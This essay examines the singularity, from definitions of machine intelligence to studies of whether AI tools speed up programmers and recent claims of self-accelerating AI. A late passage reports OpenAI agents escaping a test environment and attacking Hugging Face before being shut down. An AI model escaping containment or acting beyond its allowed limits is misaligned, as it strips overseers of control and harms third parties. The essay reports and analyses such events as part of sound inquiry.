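| *π* | The agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
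| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| *V(μ, π)* | The total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, which lies between 0 and 1 |
| *K(μ)* | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer |
| *Υ(π)* | The agent's universal intelligence |

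Each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When test-takers must say which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

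The score has an upper limit because an agent can earn at most 1 in each environment and the weights add up to no more than 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines could approach its score without reaching it. Hutter admits that, at face value, this limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

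He replies that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might still decide who survives or transforms the universe. He compares this to races won by a split second, which he calls "an admittedly weak analogy". The formula provides a better reason. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe chess to the reference computer, perfect chess adds less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Designing a vaccine or running a company presumably takes even more bits to describe. Two agents could therefore have nearly identical scores because both do well in the simplest environments, even if only one could do anything useful in a laboratory.

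The same weighting produces some odd rankings. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple learning program that records which actions earned a reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because human brains specialize in processing information from human senses. Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit but cannot rule it out. If they were, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them.

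Legg and Hutter say that the choice of reference computer makes little difference, as long as it is reasonable. But someone could build the rules of chess into a reference computer. Chess might then take only a few bits to describe, and Deep Blue would get a respectable score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

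Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conclude that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Any real test can use only a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to testing whether a sequence of digits is random. Anyone who knows the tests in advance can construct a patterned sequence that passes them all, but that doesn't justify redefining randomness as passing those tests. Likewise, a high score on a fixed set of intelligence tests is only evidence of intelligence, and weaker evidence if the machine's builders knew the tests.

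The measure at least separates intelligence from speed, as Chalmers wanted. The environment waits for the agent's next action, so an emulation running a thousand times faster than the original would get the same score.

### Whether human measures distort

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. There is some evidence for this. Legg and Hutter note that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence but which are now trivial for any computer. Animal tests have a similar problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights and sounds would underestimate them.

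Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work for a less human-centred measure.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Dennett's point makes the singularity unimportant, but it doesn't help much with judging a particular machine. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, which is why a short test can predict performance at school or work. These correlations may not hold in a machine with a completely different design. It could score higher than any human on such a test and still be bad at most of what the test predicts in people.

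### Walsh's doubts about growth without limit

In 2016, Walsh expected machines to become more intelligent than people in 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth was improbable. He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Superhuman intelligence could therefore arrive without a singularity in his sense, whereas Vinge defined the singularity as that arrival.

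Walsh sees no reason why machines reaching the human level should be a tipping point, since that level is one region of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. Believers in the singularity answer that humans are special because they can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, namely that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start a singularity. He allows that some other level could be a tipping point.

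Progress might also slow down because the problems get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further, which he called the "complexity brake". Chalmers expects the opposite because he thinks small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing was one of several people working towards the computer at about the same time, and they could all use earlier work.

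Finally, Walsh points out that some problems get harder faster than machines are likely to improve. Suppose a delivery company wants the best possible schedule, and each extra delivery doubles the number of schedules it has to check. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more deliveries. Approximate methods often do much better, but Walsh notes that they have limits too.

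All these limits would apply to people as well, so they do not show that machines cannot surpass us. They could make growth level off, but nobody knows whether this would happen just above the human level or far beyond it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that the limit is either close to the human level or far above it. Where growth levels off matters more than whether it is exponential when assessing what such machines could do to the world.

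### A machine that looks up its answers

So far we have judged intelligence by results. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine intended to show that results are not enough. The machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject. To build it, programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The number of these conversations is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

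When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is over. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit or wisdom in its replies came from the programmers.

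Block expects critics to say that this just gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only using each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop admiring his chess, although his moves would be just as good. Block concludes that we already consider how someone produces a result when judging whether it shows intelligence.

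The machine could never exist in practice. Block estimates that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Even if the team wrote only one reply to each possible remark, there would still be about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. If his opponents add that an intelligent machine must not search through an explosively large list, they concede his point that intelligence depends on a machine's inner workings.

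He is right about the meaning of the word, but the impossible size of the table still matters for real machines. A machine that handles long conversations on subjects its makers did not foresee can't be relying on a complete table, though it may rely on a partial one. Block suggests that a mixture of stored conversations and simple tricks might do as well as most people in such a test.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour differs from a person's once the hour is over, because it has nothing left to say. Block answered this objection by saying that people cannot talk forever either, since they die. This answer works for a single conversation, but a person who lives long enough can learn something that nobody had written down in advance.

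Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, made a more general objection, now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble Chinese characters into answers that read to them like a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer could not understand Chinese merely by running a program, since the man does everything the computer does. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

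Searle's objection, if it works, applies to every computer program, but Block objects only to certain ways of producing answers. He allows that people might one day build an intelligent machine by giving it general methods of learning and solving problems, and he says its intelligence would then be its own.

Neither example was about superhuman intelligence, which is hard to get from a lookup table. Like the script for a staged world, the table can contain only answers that somebody has already worked out. It could still outperform every individual, because a large team could spend years on a reply that the machine prints in a second. But if it printed a proof that no team of humans could have found, then, barring extraordinary luck, something more capable than those humans must have written the entry. A table with superhuman answers would therefore be good evidence that a superhuman intelligence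 existed somewhere, even though the table itself had none.

### When good results are enough

Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence avoids this dispute. If a system produces "apparently superintelligent outputs", he says, it will transform the world whether or not it is truly conscious or intelligent. He also thinks Searle's and Block's objections fail for a brain emulation. In his view, a system that copies both a person's outputs and the computational structure behind them also copies the important aspects of the mind. He can still deny that Block's table has a mind, since its structure is nothing like a brain's.

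Chalmers uses "apparently" to mean that the mind behind the outputs may be only apparent, while the outputs themselves really work. A drug can cure malaria even if its designer understood nothing. But if a machine invented a drug that impressed every expert and failed to cure patients, its outputs would only seem superintelligent.

Chalmers's criterion is based only on what a machine can do. If the machine's outputs really work, that is enough for anyone who wants to know how it will affect medicine, the economy or a war. It is also enough for Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine that keeps designing better machines has started the process even if it understands nothing about them.

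Knowing how well a machine answers questions is not enough to decide whether it would be wrong to switch it off, or whether an emulation of a dead friend has any experiences. It is also not enough to decide who deserves the credit, as Jones's admirers found out.

Chalmers's criterion covers everything a system would do, but observers see only what it has done so far. If two machines have given the same thousand good answers, one from a table with a thousand entries and the other by a general method, they will perform differently on question 1,001. Anyone who could look inside them could predict this before asking it. So even people who care only about results have a reason to find out how a machine produces them.

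### Lowering the standard

Someone also has to judge whether the results are good. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist with a few simple tricks. It searched for words such as "father" and replied with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

A machine passes the Turing test if a judge can't tell it from a human in conversation. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, says the test "cuts both ways" (quoted in The New Atlantis). A machine may seem intelligent because it has improved or because the people talking to it have lowered their standards. The Fortnightly Review (2010) treats this as an objection to belief in the singularity, which, like the Rapture, "can never be verified by the living".

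Lanier's two explanations lead to different predictions. If standards have fallen, judges today should be more impressed than earlier judges by the same conversations. A researcher could test this by keeping transcripts from each year and showing them to new judges in random order, without dates. If the judges still rated the recent ones much higher, lower standards could not explain the whole difference.

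Standards for intelligence can also rise. Once computers could do arithmetic and play chess, many people stopped counting those skills as signs of intelligence. An observer who keeps raising the standard could fail to recognize a superhuman machine, which is the opposite of the mistake Lanier describes.

His objection is strongest where the only test is whether people are satisfied, as in conversation, advice or companionship. It is much weaker where the answer doesn't depend on the judge, as in chess, where expecting less of a program doesn't make it win. The claim in The Fortnightly Review goes too far for the same reason. People can often check an answer they could never have found. A mathematician may follow a proof line by line without being able to invent it, and patients recover or don't, whatever anyone thinks of the doctor. A plan for the next fifty years of economic policy would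 be much harder to check. For work of that kind, people might have to choose between trusting a machine and ignoring it, without knowing whether it was wiser than they were.

Lanier (2000) takes the complaint about machines further in *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”*. He doubts that anyone can recognize a computer without a cultural context, and says that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. Even if this is true, the computer's abilities are still real, because a Martian who saw only a space heater could lose to it at chess.

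### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers also restates the argument for an explosion in terms of two abilities, without mentioning intelligence. The first, *G*, helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and programming might be an example. The second, *H*, is an ability that people care about, such as doing science.

Let *G′* be the highest level of *G* that a system is able to create. The argument makes three assumptions:

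1. People can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
2. Among the systems that follow, an increase in *G* brings at least a proportional increase in *G′*.
3. A high enough level of *G* brings any desired level of *H*.

Suppose that people have a *G* of 1 and can build a machine with a *G* of 1.1. By the second assumption, that machine can build one with a *G* of at least 1.21, which can build one with at least 1.331, and so on. After 49 generations, *G* is more than a hundred times the human level. If science needs a thousandfold rise in *G* to become a hundred times better, it reaches that point after 73 generations. The calculation doesn't include how long a generation takes. Chalmers adds that the systems must use their abilities, but they might not want to build successors, or people might stop them.

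This version avoids arguments about whether intelligence is a single thing, but it still depends on how abilities are scored. Chess skill scored from 0 to 1 cannot serve as *H*, because no amount of *G* will raise it above 1, but it can if each score *t* is converted to 1/(1 − *t*), which has no upper limit. The argument therefore means most if *H* is measured in units people already use, such as the number of diseases a system can cure or the time it takes to design a working engine.

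The third assumption is more plausible for some abilities than for others. Chalmers thinks science is more likely to improve with *G* than happiness is. He adds that excellent designers might be able to create happy systems even if they were not happy themselves.

Walsh's strongest objection is to the second assumption. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but the better speech recognizers had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people had improved with difficulty. He adds that people find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning. This is a fair warning against assuming that every impressive ability is a form of *G*. But speech recognition is a poor candidate for *G* because nobody builds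 AI by recognizing speech. Programming is a much better candidate, and Walsh's example provides little evidence about it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested testing the argument by imagining a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teachers can teach teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, in a "teaching explosion". Teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain may limit how much anyone can gain from good teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that designers of machines can change the machine's "brain". That removes one obstacle, but a 10% better designer still may not produce a 10% better design.

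The restated argument also requires less at the start than Good's does. Chalmers points out that the process could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better successors. He doubts that such systems are easy to find, since humans are the clearest example of something with this ability. But if one existed, an explosion could begin before any machine was more intelligent than people across most tasks, and superhuman intelligence in that broad sense would be a result of the explosion rather than its cause.

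## Programmers who felt faster than they were

If AI made programmers much faster and they used the extra speed to improve AI, each improvement could speed up the next, as in Chalmers's argument. Many programmers say that AI has made them much faster, but researchers have found that such impressions can differ widely from working times and records of finished software.

### A trial with sixteen developers

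METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran the best-known test between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had contributed to their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

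Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the toss, producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not improve the measured result for AI.

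The table converts the forecasts and results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

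The 19% slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been very small. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this.) Even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving the developers believed in.

The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task, so they had not simply misread the clock. They could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged how long a task took compared with how long it would have taken without AI, a comparison nobody can observe directly. Schmidhuber blamed memory for the way lists of milestones crowd towards the present, but these developers misjudged work they had only just finished.

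### Why AI slowed them down

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They were also idle somewhat more of the time. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but the trial did not test this.

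Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that the tools could add little. The projects were large and complex. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The tools also lacked experienced contributors' unwritten knowledge of the project.

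Over-optimism matters most for this question because the developers were free not to use AI. If they cared only about speed and had noticed that AI was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the slowdown would have shrunk towards zero. So their false impression may have helped cause the slowdown. Or they may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. The researchers could not determine how much this mattered, but it wouldn't explain why the developers thought they had saved time.

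The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other possible causes. For example, developers may have used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, or done more than the task required. The researchers found evidence against the remaining six, including cheating and unfamiliar editing software. They warn that the trial was too small to test each cause separately.

They also warn against generalizing the result to typical programmers, and they did not expect it to hold for later models. The sixteen participants were experts working on code they knew well, and AI may help much more with a new or unfamiliar project.

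### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The results, published in February, showed that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speed-up, although both estimates suggest one, where the first trial found a slowdown.

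METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

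An example shows how much held-back tasks could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will find no saving.

METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before. That inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developers' own sense of which tasks AI would shorten. Their reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued it, but they might have valued it for making the work easier rather than faster.

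Some evidence suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This is one person's analysis, and it cannot include tasks that nobody submitted.

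### Saving time on work that would not have happened

Even an accurate measure of time saved can exaggerate progress, because people choose different work when some tasks become faster. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the chart is worth only an hour of the researcher's time, the researcher would not have built it by hand, and the tenfold speedup has added almost nothing.

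METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, an article for investors, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be heavily overrepresented. The value figures are also respondents' own estimates, and nobody checked them against output.

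METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead used records of seven of its own technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they gave it. The analyst treated these estimates as a soft upper limit and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

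### A company that set out to double its output

Records of what programmers produce don't depend on how productive they feel, but researchers still have to choose what to count. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests (code changes the company had accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

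The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many (2.31 times on the company's own measure). Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46, combining an immediate jump of about 12% with further gains as developers used the tools more.

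The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some of the gain may come from keen or busy people. Methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started gave smaller estimates, one of them indistinguishable from zero. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average. The gain was 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on mature projects.

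The extra work seems to be real. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people had split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, though that figure might not reflect a slow decline in quality.

Its reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. On a small scale, this is progress too fast for people to follow, because of the amount of code rather than any superhuman quality that made it impossible to understand.

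### From lines of code to finished software

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes an MIT economist who hears that developers now do in minutes what used to take a day. The article is about *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study measured the effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that work on a task alone. It measured these effects at successive stages of production, including commits (saved sets of related changes) and releases (numbered versions of the finished software).

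| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The 180% is the sum of effects on different groups, people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. It also includes agents working alone, which cannot publish releases. Without them, commits rose by 145%, still far more than releases.

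The researchers did not assign the tools at random. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. They checked the method by applying it to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, so busy periods around adoption probably cannot explain the whole result. The percentages also give occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%.

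Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

*[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If a tool produced an unlimited amount of code, *G* would be infinite and *θG^ρ* would be zero, but the number of finished files would rise by only 59%. Applying the formula to the next four stages (commits, pull requests, projects and releases) reduces the gain to about 9%.

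The researchers describe the model as highly stylized, and it assumes the same two values at every stage. Its limit applies to a tool that only writes code, so agents that also prepare pull requests were able to exceed it. The bottleneck could move to a later stage as machines take over more of the work, but the model shows how a huge increase in one quantity can leave the final output almost unchanged.

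Developers can also publish more software without people using more of it. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new applications a month before spring 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new applications received in their first three months did not rise. The extra applications may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them. The study covers public code and consumer applications, so it provides little evidence about software that companies build for themselves.

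The two studies of output also suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect among the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply after a better model appeared in November 2025, and they attribute the rise mostly to improved models. The study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as each developer used the tools more, but could not separate this from the effect of better models, because both increased over the same months. Demirer's early users were also gaining experience as the models improved, so the timing of the jump suggests that better models caused it but does not prove it. If learning explains most of the growth, it should slow once developers have mastered the tools, whereas better models could keep raising output.

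### When growth feels slower than it is

People can also make the opposite mistake through exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when each increase builds on the last. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue rapidly growing series by intuition. In one case, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants had to predict its value five years later. If the trend continues, the answer is above 20,000. Someone who kept adding the last increase of 93 would say 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

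Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked the same bias to people's underestimates of the cost of loans and the growth of savings. Money that earns 7% a year grows to 7.6 times its original value in 30 years, but someone who forgets the interest on the interest will expect only 3.1 times. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to see the spread of Covid-19 as linear during the first wave in the United States. In their experiments, warning people about the bias did improve their estimates, so the bias may be easier to correct in some settings than in others.

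This doesn't contradict METR's trial, because the tasks are different. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to predict how a series of numbers would continue, while the developers had to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI. A person could easily make both mistakes, overestimating what AI did for them this morning and underestimating what it will do in five years if its abilities keep compounding. METR's trial is no reason to assume that people always exaggerate technological progress.

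Exponential growth bias could make progress seem to accelerate even when the growth rate is constant. Suppose that a machine's score doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and that an observer always expects the last increase to repeat. After seeing 2 and 4, the observer expects 6 and gets 8, and then expects 12 and gets 16. The observer's error doubles every year, so the observer may conclude each time that progress has just sped up, although the doubling time has not changed. These experiments did not test this inference.

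### What a feeling of speed can measure

METR's first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, even immediately after using it. Feeling faster is therefore weak evidence that measured output has changed, and the same caution applies to AI companies' estimates of faster research when they rely on staff impressions. Still, developers' refusal to give up AI is some indication of how much they value it, and their forecasts may help identify the tasks on which it saves time.

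None of these studies tested whether a machine was more intelligent than a person, and changes in programmers' speed cannot settle that question. A brilliant assistant could still slow down someone who had to check every answer. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution to their developers' tasks, though the agents left out tests and documentation. Nor would a speed-up show superhuman intelligence, because programmers also gain from faster computers and better editing software, which nobody considers intelligent.

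If a developer goes from finishing 20 changes a month to 40 and stays at 40, output has doubled once, which is not a runaway process. For output to keep accelerating, some of those changes would have to improve the next generation of tools, and the gains would have to remain after review, testing and release each time.

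## Whether AI progress in 2025 and 2026 counts as a singularity

Programmers at AI companies write some of the software that goes into the next generation of their own tools. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, say the singularity has already begun. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI has started to speed up its own development.

### What Altman, Musk and Amodei claim

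In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not define the event horizon. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which fits a later passage where Altman says that existing tools will help people build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but grants that no system yet updates its own code without people.

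Altman gives no reason to think that people have lost the ability to turn back, as a traveller does at the edge of a black hole, and the process he describes has no sharp boundary. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that wonders soon become routine. He says the curve of progress is smooth but "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Exponential growth looks this way at every date, as Kelly argued in the essay he republished in 2026, so this appearance cannot help to show that a takeoff started in 2025.

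Altman's definition is closest to Kurzweil's, since both describe rapid change that follows a smooth curve. He could not have meant Vinge's, because he wrote that humanity was only "close to building digital superintelligence". He did say that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it. That reliance is a form of influence, which a popular search engine would also have.

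A year later, Altman went further. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him from a podcast in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." At about the same time, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances. These included an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after the agents had escaped from a test environment.

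Musk had been saying this since January, when LaPresse (2026) quoted him as saying that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". In LaPresse's account of the interview, AI is accelerating exponentially and surpassing human intelligence, which combines Kurzweil's definition with Vinge's. But that same month, he told an audience at Davos that there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year", or in 2027 at the latest (The Star, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, 2026). By Vinge's definition, that forecast put the singularity in the future.

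Ma (2026) reported that in February Elon Musk described a website where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity, which he had already declared under way. Electrek (2026) adds that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, and suggests that his claims are meant to distract from Tesla's falling sales. His motives don't show that he is wrong, but his record is a good reason to give his dates little weight.

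In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific claim than Altman or Musk, with a measurable change of speed, a rough date and a cause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that since about the summer AI "has been advancing drastically faster", driven mainly by "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This is Good's mechanism, or the start of it. Amodei also warned that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, which is close to what the event-horizon school expects.

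Amodei calls the process recursive self-improvement and says that it is "starting to happen". Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the same term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing machines that help people build better machines. On 30 November, he confirmed that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but said that they might be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

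Brian Jackson, a research director at a technology consultancy, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack on Hugging Face did not show that the singularity had come. The agents were still working on a task people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In a singularity, Jackson said, AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the definitions from Ulam's to Eden's requires this. An intelligence explosion could still occur if each machine designed a better one only because people told it to.

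### What the tests count

Testing Amodei's claim that AI is advancing faster requires a measure of AI's abilities, and the best-known measures count quite different things. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long skilled people take to do the task. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, mostly on software tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also uses this curve to find an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding what to delegate without checking.

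Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also runs FrontierMath, whose hardest tier contains research-level mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Anthropic's own index measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads".

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
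|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Research that Claude "leads" (self-reported) | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

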